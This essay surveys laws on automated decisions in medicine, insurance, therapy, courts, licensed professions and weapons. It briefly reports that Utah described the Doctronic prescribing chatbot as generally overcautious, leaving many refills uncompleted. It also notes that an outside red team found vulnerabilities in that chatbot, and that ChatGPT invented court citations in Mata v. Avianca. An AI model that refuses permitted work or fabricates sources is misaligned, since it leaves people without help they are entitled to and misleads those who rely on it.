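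A program that reads the record of a woman with type 2 diabetes and shows her doctor a list of suitable drugs, with the reasons for each, can fall outside the FDA's definition of a medical device. It would be a device if it chose the drug and sent the prescription itself, or if it advised her instead of her doctor. Software that looks for disease in a photograph of her retina is a device even if an eye specialist checks every result. The specialist can look at the same photograph, so the rule on images has little to do with human control. It keeps a kind of product that the FDA has overseen for many years under regulation.

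The FDA has become more tolerant of software that gives a single answer. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports criticism of the agency's 2022 guidance, which treated a specific recommendation as directing the doctor's judgment. The FDA still reads the law that way, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program may now recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. A doctor has less reason to consider alternatives when shown one suggestion instead of a list, so exempt software can now come closer to making the decision itself.

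The exemption also depends on how much time the doctor has. Under the FDA guidance, reproduced in full in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't qualify, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. According to the guidance, automation bias also increases when a decision is urgent. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble can therefore be exempt, but one that estimates the risk for the next 24 hours can't.

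These conditions concern what the maker intends. The FDA recommends that makers describe their data, methods and test results in plain language, and makers may sometimes have to test whether doctors can use the explanation. But nobody has to show that doctors in a working hospital read it, so the software could still be exempt even if they accepted every suggestion without reading the explanation.

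Software that fails the conditions can still make decisions, but its maker has to comply with device law. The FDA may then authorise the software to work without a doctor. In effect, the law accepts as a safeguard either a doctor who can check each recommendation or an agency that regulates the product.

### Europe's Rule 11

The EU's Medical Device Regulation places less emphasis on the doctor. Its Rule 11 classifies software by the harm that decisions based on the software's information could cause. The table follows OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11*, an explanation of official guidance last revised in June 2025.

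| What a wrong decision could cause | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible deterioration | III |
| Serious deterioration or surgery | IIb |
| Less serious harm | IIa |

Software that monitors the body is in class IIa, or in IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. Most other software is in class I, where makers can largely certify their own products. An outside organization has to check products in class IIa and above.

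The list of diabetes drugs that escapes device regulation in the United States would probably be at least class IIa in the EU, because the doctor uses it to choose a treatment, even if she can review the reasoning. An advantage of the EU rule is that it doesn't rely on a check she may never make. But the rule is costly, and the consultancy Johner Institute warns that it could further undermine Europe's ability to innovate. It is also hard to apply, since almost any treatment decision could kill someone in unlucky cases.

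AI that needs an outside check under device law will also come under the AI Act's oversight rules, but neither law generally requires a doctor to approve each result.

### Diagnosis without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, long before the patient notices. Doctors recommend regular eye examinations to catch it early, but many patients miss them. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first system to screen for the condition without a specialist interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software's output is either a referral to an eye specialist or an instruction to test again in 12 months.

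*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten American clinics. The staff who ran the system had no experience photographing retinas and got four hours of training. Professional photographers then took more detailed images, and specialists at an independent reading centre graded them. The researchers compared the software's results with these grades, not with an ordinary doctor's judgment.

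Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. The software caught 173 of them (87%), just above the researchers' 85% minimum. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (90%). So 65 people without the condition would have made an unnecessary trip to a specialist, and 25 people who had it would have been told they could wait a year. The condition usually advances slowly, so the next test may catch what the first one missed. The software checks only for diabetic retinopathy, whereas an eye specialist might also notice glaucoma.

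The FDA cleared two competitors, EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, began paying for such tests in 2021. Clinics were slow to adopt them. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu and colleagues, 2023) found only about 15,000 claims in a large database.

The best argument for these systems comes from a trial by Wolf and colleagues (2024), *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*. They randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI test during a clinic visit or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group completed the examination, compared with 22% of the second group within six months. A test that catches 87% of cases is much better than no examination, which is the alternative for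 many patients.

**Chest X-rays.** In 2022, ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received a European class IIb certificate for reporting on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. It completes a report only if it classifies the image as normal with high confidence, and a radiologist reports on the rest.

Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested software for reporting chest X-rays without a radiologist on images of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. It flagged 99% of the abnormal images. The hospitals' radiologists had reported abnormalities in only 72% of them, though radiologists may leave minor or familiar changes out of a report on a particular complaint. The software achieved its high rate by being extremely cautious. It cleared only 120 of the 429 normal images, so it would have spared radiologists from writing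 about 8% of their reports.

ChestLink reports only normal results, much like a bank's software that may approve loans but not refuse them. A mistaken approval mostly costs the bank money, but a mistaken "normal" can leave a patient with an untreated tumour, so ChestLink has to be very cautious.

Even with the certificate, a hospital may need a doctor to take responsibility for a report that no doctor has read. This is because EU radiation protection law places every medical exposure, including the evaluation of its result, under the clinical responsibility of a practitioner.

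### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah has let AI authorise medicines, which goes further than allowing screening software, which doesn't treat anyone. Under its "regulatory sandbox", the state can suspend particular rules for one company for a limited time to find out whether those rules should change.

Doctronic, the first such service for prescriptions, launched in January 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that it costs $4 and covers about 190 medicines, including drugs for diabetes, blood pressure and asthma. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), a chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about her medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or, if something needs more attention, refers her to a doctor. The chatbot may not start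 a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026).

Human involvement decreases in three phases. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each group of medicines before they reach a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 after they do. Doctors then check a random sample. The service could originally move to the next phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that each group must now reach 250 separately. This is sensible because a good record with cholesterol pills is little evidence that the service handles heart drugs well. The state also removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list of medicines the service can renew.

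The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the pilot in a letter of 20 April, signed by 11 of its 14 members, and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing* quotes the board's main argument, that overseeing refills is "a task reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners", because each one requires a reassessment of the patient. The state refused to suspend the pilot, saying that doctors were still reviewing every renewal, which addressed the board's worry about the first phase but not about the third.

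The evidence so far is thin. After about three months, regulators had heard of no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. An outside team that tried to trick the system found potential vulnerabilities. From January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests, according to state data that journalists obtained and Nonalgorithmic relayed. The low number may partly reflect caution, since slides from the State of Utah describe the system as generally overcautious.

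The company publicises a 97% agreement rate between its AI and human doctors. According to the state's slides, doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is a fair comparison, but doctors and the AI can all miss the same drug interaction if the patient forgot to mention a medicine. The ACP, which represents American specialists in internal medicine, argues that agreement alone doesn't show that the tool is safe to use independently with all kinds of patients. To find out whether it is safe, the state would have to track what happens to patients after the renewal.

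### A new prescription for acne

A renewal continues a treatment that a doctor chose, but in October 2026 Utah let an AI choose the initial treatment. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that Nolla Health's system would write acne prescriptions from $4.99 a month. Patients fill out a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. The system diagnoses the acne and selects from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. It can't prescribe pills, and minors, pregnant women and people with severe acne aren't eligible.

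ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) sets out the stages:

| Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| After that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every side effect and every case that the system passed on |

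ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the later reviews as daily and then weekly, but the state's account also lists weekly reviews followed by a monthly sample. To advance, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

By the final stage, most patients get a prescription that no doctor has looked at. Each is still issued under a physician's licence, and the company must carry malpractice insurance or cover claims from its own funds. Utah's rule has then changed from requiring a human to approve prescriptions to requiring a named human to be accountable for the result. An injured patient therefore has somebody to sue, but it is less clear whether this is fair to the physician, who may never have seen the case. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects that under such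 designs human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

Utah says it chooses what to test based on risk, and the risks of acne cream are small. The greater the harm from a wrong answer, and the harder it is to undo, the less willing the state is to allow a pilot. Rule 11 and Canada's directive on automated decisions are based on similar reasoning. Utah also requires more agreement for some drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a separate pilot for psychiatric medicines requires more than 98% agreement in the first phase and more than 99% in the second.

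Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed the FDA's permission. The agency's four conditions for exemption suggest that it is a device, because it analyses images taken for a medical purpose and gives its results to patients. Either would rule out the exemption. Doctronic also deals with patients directly. Its executives consider its system part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. For now, the federal limit on autonomous prescribing depends more on the FDA's willingness to enforce the law than on what the law requires.

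### When an insurer refuses to pay

Utah's pilot programs let software give patients medicine, and other states have passed laws to stop software from denying patients care. American health insurers often pay for a treatment only if they consider it medically necessary, and many use algorithms to help decide whether it is.

Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may deny, delay or change a request for insurance coverage on grounds of medical necessity. If a woman with diabetes asks her insurer to pay for a glucose monitor, software can help review the request, but it must take her own medical history and circumstances into account and can't rely solely on data about groups of patients. The law doesn't prevent the insurer from approving the monitor automatically.

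Other states word the rule differently. A 2025 Texas law bars automated systems from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly". Arizona has required a medical director to review each such denial personally since July 2026. Nebraska prohibits using AI as the sole basis for a denial, which gives insurers more freedom to use AI, just as the word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR permits more automation. None of these laws sets a minimum time for the review, so a physician who signs denials in seconds might comply with the letter of some of them.

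Most Americans with insurance through a job are in plans where the employer pays the medical bills itself, and federal law exempts those plans from state insurance rules. For the private plans that serve Medicare patients, a federal rule requires a physician or another suitable professional to review denials based on medical necessity.

The main reason for these laws would remain even if the algorithms were more accurate. An insurer saves money when it refuses a claim, so it could set even an excellent system to refuse borderline cases. The insurer's medical director may feel the same pressure, but is a physician who can be questioned about a particular patient and could lose their licence. That makes systematic refusals somewhat riskier for the company.

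### Therapy

Illinois adopted a stricter rule in August 2025. Under its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, nobody may offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling and, with the client's consent, for transcribing or analysing recorded sessions. They may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions or detect emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

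The Illinois law goes further than California's insurance law, because a chatbot sold as therapy would be illegal even if it outperformed every therapist in the state. That fits the survey by Friis and Riley, in which marriage and family therapists were among the workers people most objected to replacing. Legislators also had the more practical concern that a person in crisis may not recognise bad advice, which a chatbot can give to thousands of people at once.

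The act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. It may therefore not cover a general-purpose chatbot that comforts someone after a divorce. Many Americans use such chatbots for emotional support, so the law probably affects what companies advertise more than where people seek help. If it drives away specialised products while general ones remain, some users could get less suitable help.

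Illinois residents can't lawfully buy therapy from a machine, but Utah again chose differently. Its 2025 law allows mental health chatbots, requires them to disclose that they are AI, and limits their use of personal information.

### Does accuracy move the line?

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) gives the results of a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. The study compared Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases step by step, asking questions and ordering tests before settling on a diagnosis.

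| Cases | AI correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians could use reference materials. In a version of the study that Microsoft released in 2025, physicians couldn't, and they solved only 20% of the journal's cases. The participants and cases may have differed, but the test conditions clearly matter. The journal's cases are also a harsh test for generalists, who in practice would send many of these patients to a specialist. The emergency cases partly answer that objection, because they were more ordinary and the AI still led by 33 points.

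Simulation removes some of the hardest parts of the job. A real patient may be confused, leave out the important symptom or be unable to wait for a test. In the 2025 version, another AI model supplied the findings on request and made up plausible results for tests that the original report didn't mention. A doctor at a bedside has to notice for herself that a patient looks grey. Emergency doctors also often need to rule out conditions that could soon kill the patient, which doesn't always require the correct diagnosis. The study is strong evidence that the AI reasons better from written findings, but it can't show that patients would live longer if the AI were in charge.

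Even a successful trial on real patients would lift only some of the legal limits on the system. The FDA could authorise it as a device, as it did with the eye test, and Utah could approve another pilot. But accuracy wouldn't exempt the system from device law, because the exemption depends on whether a doctor can review the reasoning. An opaque system that is nearly always right doesn't qualify, even though a mediocre one that explains itself can. The laws in California and Illinois make no exception for better software, so legislators would have to change them.

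Utah's method could also hold back software that is more accurate than physicians. It lets software advance when it agrees often enough with physicians, which works for refills and mild acne because physicians are usually right about those. On Microsoft's hardest cases, an AI that is right 83% of the time could agree with physicians who are right 36% of the time on at most 53% of cases, even if they made the same mistakes wherever both were wrong, so it would fail a 95% agreement test. To let such a system advance, regulators would need to judge it against something more reliable than a practising doctor, such as the reading centre in the eye trial or what later happened to the patients.

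## Which acts are reserved for judges and licensed professionals?

Better accuracy is a weaker argument for replacing judges with machines than for replacing doctors, because a patient's outcome can show whether a diagnosis was right, but no later event shows whether a burglar deserved two years in prison or three.

### The final decision in court

The EU and China both allow AI to assist judges but not to replace them. Under *Recital 61* of the EU AI Act (2024), "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". In its *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the Supreme People's Court told Chinese courts that AI may never decide in a judge's place, however far the technology advances. Judges may use AI output only for reference, and they remain responsible for the ruling.

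The European principle appears in a recital, which creates no legal duty of its own. The Act's articles merely classify as high-risk the software that helps judges interpret facts and law. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that suggests wording for the final decision based on the outcomes of similar cases. Software that removes names from published judgments is not classified as high-risk.

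In China, the same document that reserves rulings for judges encourages courts to use AI to draft legal documents, suggest similar cases and warn when a ruling departs from the usual pattern. The document lists these warnings under court management, so they presumably reach a judge's superiors. They could help courts treat similar defendants alike. But a judge who has to justify every unusual sentence to a superior may stop giving them, even though a human still signs each ruling.

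### Risk scores in sentencing and parole

In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court had to decide how much a computer's forecast may influence a sentence. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Before sentencing, the trial judge received scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely offenders are to commit another crime. It rated Loomis high-risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk scores.

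Loomis objected that he couldn't check his scores because the company kept its method secret, and that the scores described a group of similar offenders instead of him. The court upheld his sentence but limited how judges may use the scores, as reported in FindLaw's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*. Judges may use a score to keep a low-risk offender out of prison or to set the terms of probation. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Each report must also warn judges that the method is secret, that nobody has validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it may rate too many minority offenders as high-risk.

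The court expected better tools to ease some of its concerns, but another of its reasons would apply even to a perfect tool. A sentence is partly a punishment for what someone did, and a forecast of future crimes can't show how much punishment that person deserves.

The limits are hard to apply, though. Judges may also consider the score when they assess whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, as long as it isn't the determining factor. An offender who can't will usually go to prison, so a permitted use of the score can lead to the result the court prohibited. In Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the law professor Christopher Slobogin doubted that the ruling would change much, since a high score makes a lenient sentence much less likely regardless of the instructions. Loomis's judge maintained that the sentence would have been the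 same without the score, but nobody else can check that, and the judge may not be able to either.

New York and Louisiana use risk scores very differently in parole decisions. In New York, a parole board that refuses to release someone despite favourable scores must identify the scores it departed from and give a reason specific to that person, which makes refusals harder. Louisiana changed its law in 2024 so that prisoners can get a parole hearing only if a computerised tool rates them as low-risk. The tool relies mainly on a prisoner's past, and the board can't overrule it for someone who has changed since. A score can therefore rule out parole before any board member has met the prisoner, although fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision on parole.

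### A Colombian judge and ChatGPT

In January 2023, a Colombian appeal judge ruled that a health insurer had to stop charging an autistic boy's family for part of his care. The judge had asked ChatGPT questions about the case and copied its answers into the ruling. Colombia's Constitutional Court then examined whether the judge or ChatGPT had decided the case.

The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* found no violation of the right to a fair process, because the judge had decided the case and given reasons before turning to ChatGPT. The justices inferred this from the order of the judge's ruling, which sets out the judge's position, the applicable law and the solution before it introduces the chatbot. This is weak evidence, since a judge who asked the chatbot first could write the ruling in the same order.

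The justices also set rules for future cases. The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), the judiciary's governing body, summarised them in a guide for every court. A ruling made by AI without a judge's own assessment is invalid. Judges may not have AI interpret the facts, weigh the evidence, give the reasons or reach the decision. If they use AI, they must tell the parties what it did and verify its output. They may ask a general-purpose chatbot for descriptive information but not how to resolve a case.

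These rules reserve more for the judge than Recital 61 does. A judge who lets software weigh the evidence and then makes the final decision might satisfy the European wording, but would not satisfy the Colombian rule. The justices added that courts should reassess the guidance as the technology develops, whereas China's court ruled out changing its rule on the decision itself, however the technology develops.

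### Letting the parties choose a machine

Sir Geoffrey Vos, who headed the civil courts of England and Wales until October 2026, expects machines to decide many routine cases. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026) predicted that they would start with cases where both sides agree to this, and that parties would soon agree automatically because machines are so much faster and cheaper. His usual example is compensation for personal injury, where much of the work is comparing a claim with recent awards. He would keep human judges for final appeals about basic legal rights and for developing the law.

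Vos (2025), in *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, explained that someone who disagrees with an automated pension decision can challenge it in court, but a judge's decision is "the end of the road". A society might therefore accept software in a benefits office and reject it in a courtroom, even if the software is equally accurate in both.

The right to appeal to a human judge protects people less than it seems to. Vos acknowledged that if people keep this right, many will ask why a machine shouldn't make the routine initial decisions. But appeals cost money, and he also pointed out that appeal judges don't overturn a ruling just because they would have seen the facts differently. For most people who lose a case, the initial decision is therefore final in practice.

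Vos once said that nobody would accept a machine making emotional decisions. By 2025, he acknowledged that some people might prefer a machine to decide a child custody dispute because it would take the emotion out.

Vos thinks a court can't impose a machine judge on anyone without new legislation. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal", and he thinks an AI probably doesn't qualify, although he can see both sides. But for private arbitration, Vos (2026) argued in *AI in Arbitration* that businesses that can already choose which law applies to their dispute should also be free to choose a machine to resolve it.

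The American Arbitration Association, a large provider of private dispute resolution, has offered an "AI Arbitrator" since November 2025. It handles only two-party construction disputes that it can settle from documents. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), this limit excludes cases that depend on whether a witness is credible.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes software that handles a case only if both parties opt in. The software summarises their claims and evidence, and they can correct the summaries. It then analyses the main issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and issues. The association reports that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less.

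So the parties agree that a person will approve or change a machine's draft, not that the machine will decide. They never see the draft, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator rewrote it or merely signed it. Two construction companies with lawyers can probably judge whether the savings are worth that risk. Consent would be less convincing from an injured person who could wait two years for a judge or get an answer from a machine today, because the delay would put pressure on them to agree.

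### Judges who could be defendants

Vos wants human judges where no further appeal is possible. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue for human judgment at every level of the courts, because in a democracy the people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. A juror can think that she might have been in the defendant's place, which makes the verdict part of a community governing itself. A machine cannot stand trial, so it cannot judge in this sense, however accurate it is. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would accept robot judges once robots could also be put on trial.

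Henderson and Brennan-Marquez connect this to mercy in a later paper, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023). They consider mercy essential to a humane legal system and impossible to automate. A programmer could make software shorten the sentences of remorseful first offenders, but that would just be a more lenient rule. On their view, mercy has to come from someone who could have needed it.

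Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal is a means to other ends, which a society might achieve in other ways under AI judges. For example, if the aim is to stop judges from being careless with other people's freedom, strict public control of the software might also do that. Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether being judged by an equal has value apart from its effect on the verdict. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think it does, since they would keep human judgment in some areas even if machines produced better results in every respect.

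Human judges don't fully meet the standard either. A judge with a secure salary is subject to the same theft laws as everyone else but is unlikely ever to steal food. Jurors chosen at random come closer. The argument is persuasive for criminal punishment, where the community condemns one of its members, but it gives two construction companies little reason to avoid the AI Arbitrator.

### The robot-court experiments

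*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which people saw proceedings led by a machine as less fair than those led by a human. The researchers call this difference a "human-AI fairness gap". If people object to robot judges because a machine can't stand trial, better procedures shouldn't change their minds.

According to a summary from the New York State Bar Association (2024), giving litigants a hearing before the AI judge and making its decisions easier to interpret both reduced the gap in perceived fairness between AI and human judges, and may even have eliminated it. In some circumstances, people thought a robot court was no less fair than a human one. Chen and colleagues traced the gap mainly to doubts about the machine's accuracy and thoroughness, and less to a feeling that it hadn't let litigants speak or hadn't understood their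 perspective. Better software could address the doubts about accuracy and thoroughness.

The remaining gap in perceived fairness depends on which kind of human court people have in mind. A robot judge that holds a hearing could seem as fair as a human who decides from written documents alone, but less fair than a human who also holds a hearing. The participants were also judging other people's cases, and might be less willing to accept a robot judge if their own freedom were at stake.

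A follow-up study, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Adding human review eliminated the fairness gap even when the person barely examined the recommendation. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among some others.

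This second result is easier to reconcile with role reversal, because the person with the final say could in principle stand trial, even if they did very little. It is also worrying, because if a court can satisfy most of the public by adding a judge who barely reviews the machine's output, public confidence is poor evidence that anyone is checking the machine. These findings don't refute Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, whose argument is about what makes punishment legitimate, not what people find fair.

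### Licences and signatures

Outside the courts, few laws explicitly bar machines from doing a professional's work, but licensing has a similar effect. Software can't hold a licence, so a licensed person has to stay involved. That person often has to sign the result and can lose their licence if the work is bad. How much they must do varies by profession.

Lawyers may let AI write almost anything as long as they check it. In American federal courts, a lawyer's signature on a document certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm after they submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented and then stood by them. The judge added that using a reliable AI tool for help is not inherently improper. Under 2024 guidance from the American Bar Association, how much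 a lawyer should check depends on the tool and the task. El Cronista (2026) reported that Colombia's Supreme Court has also punished a lawyer for filing legal material that AI had made up.

In 2025, the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales went further and authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small unpaid debts. The software needs the client's approval before each step and doesn't suggest case law, where invented sources are a particular risk. Named solicitors are accountable for everything it produces. Vos's distinction helps explain why regulators allow this for lawyers and not for judges. Legal advice doesn't change anyone's rights by itself, and a client who doubts it can ask another lawyer.

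Engineers have a stricter rule than lawyers, who can adopt a brief written by a machine if they check every source. In the United States, a licensed engineer must put a personal seal on the plans for many structures, and may seal only work done under her "responsible charge". The model law that many states follow defines this as direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers holds that reviewing finished drawings isn't enough if the engineer had no part in developing them. An engineer who only checked and sealed a machine's plans for a footbridge would be breaking the rule, even if she found no mistakes.

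The difference makes sense because a bad legal citation is easier to catch than a bad engineering assumption. A lawyer can look up a cited case in minutes, and the opposing side has good reason to do the same. A wrong assumption about the soil under a footbridge may not show in the drawings, and the people who cross the bridge have no expert checking the design for them.

Auditors sign their reports for people they never meet, mainly investors relying on a company's accounts. In the EU and Britain, an individual auditor signs the report even when a large firm did the work, and American firms must disclose who led each audit. That person may use software to search millions of transactions for anomalies but remains responsible for the opinion. The signature doesn't show how well the software worked. In 2025, Britain's audit regulator found that the largest firms generally weren't measuring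 how their automated tools affected audit quality.

### Can a machine hold office?

Company directors don't need a professional licence, but the law still expects humans to fill the role. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person. Britain requires at least one natural person on each board. The other directors may be companies, but they can't be software, because software is not a legal person.

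A title can give a machine influence even without legal authority. In 2014, the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures announced that a program called VITAL had joined its board. VITAL had no legal standing as a director, but the human directors agreed not to make investments it didn't support. This gave it something like a veto, while they kept the legal responsibility.

In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI assistant from the state's online services portal, as a minister who would take over decisions on public contracts and free them from corruption. But Albania's constitution requires ministers to be eligible for parliament, and only adult citizens are eligible. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, rather than appointing Diella to the post.

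Diella therefore has only the title, while Rama holds the office. This matters because parliament can question Rama or remove him, and neither would mean anything for Diella. The plan also had a practical weakness, because the people who write the software's criteria and choose its data can take bribes, even though the software can't. In December 2025, prosecutors placed the head of the state agency that had developed Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. Suspicion doesn't establish guilt, but the case shows that investigators would have to examine the people behind the software if a machine awarded the contracts.

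### Whom does licensing protect?

Critics argue that licensing mainly protects licence holders by keeping out cheaper competitors. A 2015 White House review partly supports them, finding that licensing tends to raise prices and that stricter rules were associated with better quality in only two of the twelve studies it examined. Those studies compared stricter and looser rules for human workers, so they don't show how clients would fare if software did the work.

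These restrictions do the most harm to people who can't afford a professional. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got too little legal help, or none, for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Many of them would get no legal help without a chatbot, much as people who can't get an automated eye test often don't get one at all.

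Defenders reply that a licence gives clients someone to hold responsible. A 2024 complaint by the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the American company DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. No lawyer's licence depended on the product, so customers had nobody to report to a bar association. But the company agreed to pay $193,000, which shows that the state can punish a firm without a licensing rule. An insured company may also be better able to compensate a client than an individual professional.

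Accountability alone is therefore a weak reason to reserve work for licence holders. A licence also gives its holder a strong personal reason to refuse. An engineer who seals an unsafe design for her employer could lose her career, and if she refuses, the employer can't simply overrule her, because the plans need a seal. This works only if she has the time and knowledge to find the problem. Someone who signs thousands of machine-made documents a week carries the risk but has little control over it.

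The case for licensing is strongest where mistakes harm people who never chose the professional, as with bridges and audits. It is weaker for a shopkeeper with an unpaid invoice, who bears most of the risk herself and might give up the claim if she had to hire a solicitor. Garfield.Law's authorisation suggests that regulators can distinguish between these cases. Its solicitors remain accountable, but the shopkeeper doesn't have to pay one of them to write each letter.

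## Who must decide to use force in war?

Human control in war depends mostly on what states agree among themselves and what each one orders its own forces to do. Armies rarely face an outside power like a regulator that can revoke an engineer's licence or a court that can order a bank to reconsider a refusal. States hold their main talks on this in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that bans or restricts particular weapons. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) describe more than ten years of these talks in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the SIPRI yearbook on arms control. States agree that humans must stay responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability can't pass to a machine, but they disagree about how much a human must do before a weapon fires.

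### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Suppose an army captain sends an armed drone to look for enemy tanks. The drone is an autonomous weapon if it finds and attacks tanks by itself, even if she watches the video and can call off an attack. It isn't one if it shows her what it has found and waits for her to pick a tank, however advanced its software. The American poll on military targets didn't distinguish between these two kinds of drone.

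Diplomats argued for years about the definition, because it determines which weapons any new rules would cover. India, Japan and Singapore wanted it to include only weapons that identify targets as well as select and engage them, partly to keep guided missiles out of the talks. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on the word "lethal". Most other states feared that this would create a loophole for weapons that only injure people or destroy objects. The compromise in the drafts kept the word but also covered systems used without killing anybody.

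The states' expert group finally agreed on a working definition in September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the group understood the definition to depend on what a system can do, not what its makers designed it for. The captain's drone therefore meets the definition if she tells it to attack any tank in the valley, because it chooses which ones. If she has chosen a particular column and the drone can attack only that column, it may fall outside the definition.

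### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The British government had said that its weapons would always be under human control, and the campaigners wanted to know what that control would involve. In their view, someone who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, doesn't really control the weapon. The phrase probably caught on partly because it was vague enough for governments to support while disagreeing about what it required.

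In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined meaningful human control more exactly. They drew on a theory of free will in which people control an action if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. They set two conditions for a weapon to be under such control.

The **tracking** condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Suppose the crew of a tank climb out with their hands up. The captain would have a decisive reason to hold fire, because the laws of war forbid attacking people who surrender. A drone that recognises only the shape of a tank would attack anyway, so it fails this condition.

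The **tracing** condition requires at least one person who designed or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others can rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose an engineer knows that a drone sometimes mistakes tractors for tanks but doesn't know where the army will use it. The captain knows that the valley is farmland but doesn't know that the drone makes this mistake. Neither understands enough to meet the condition.

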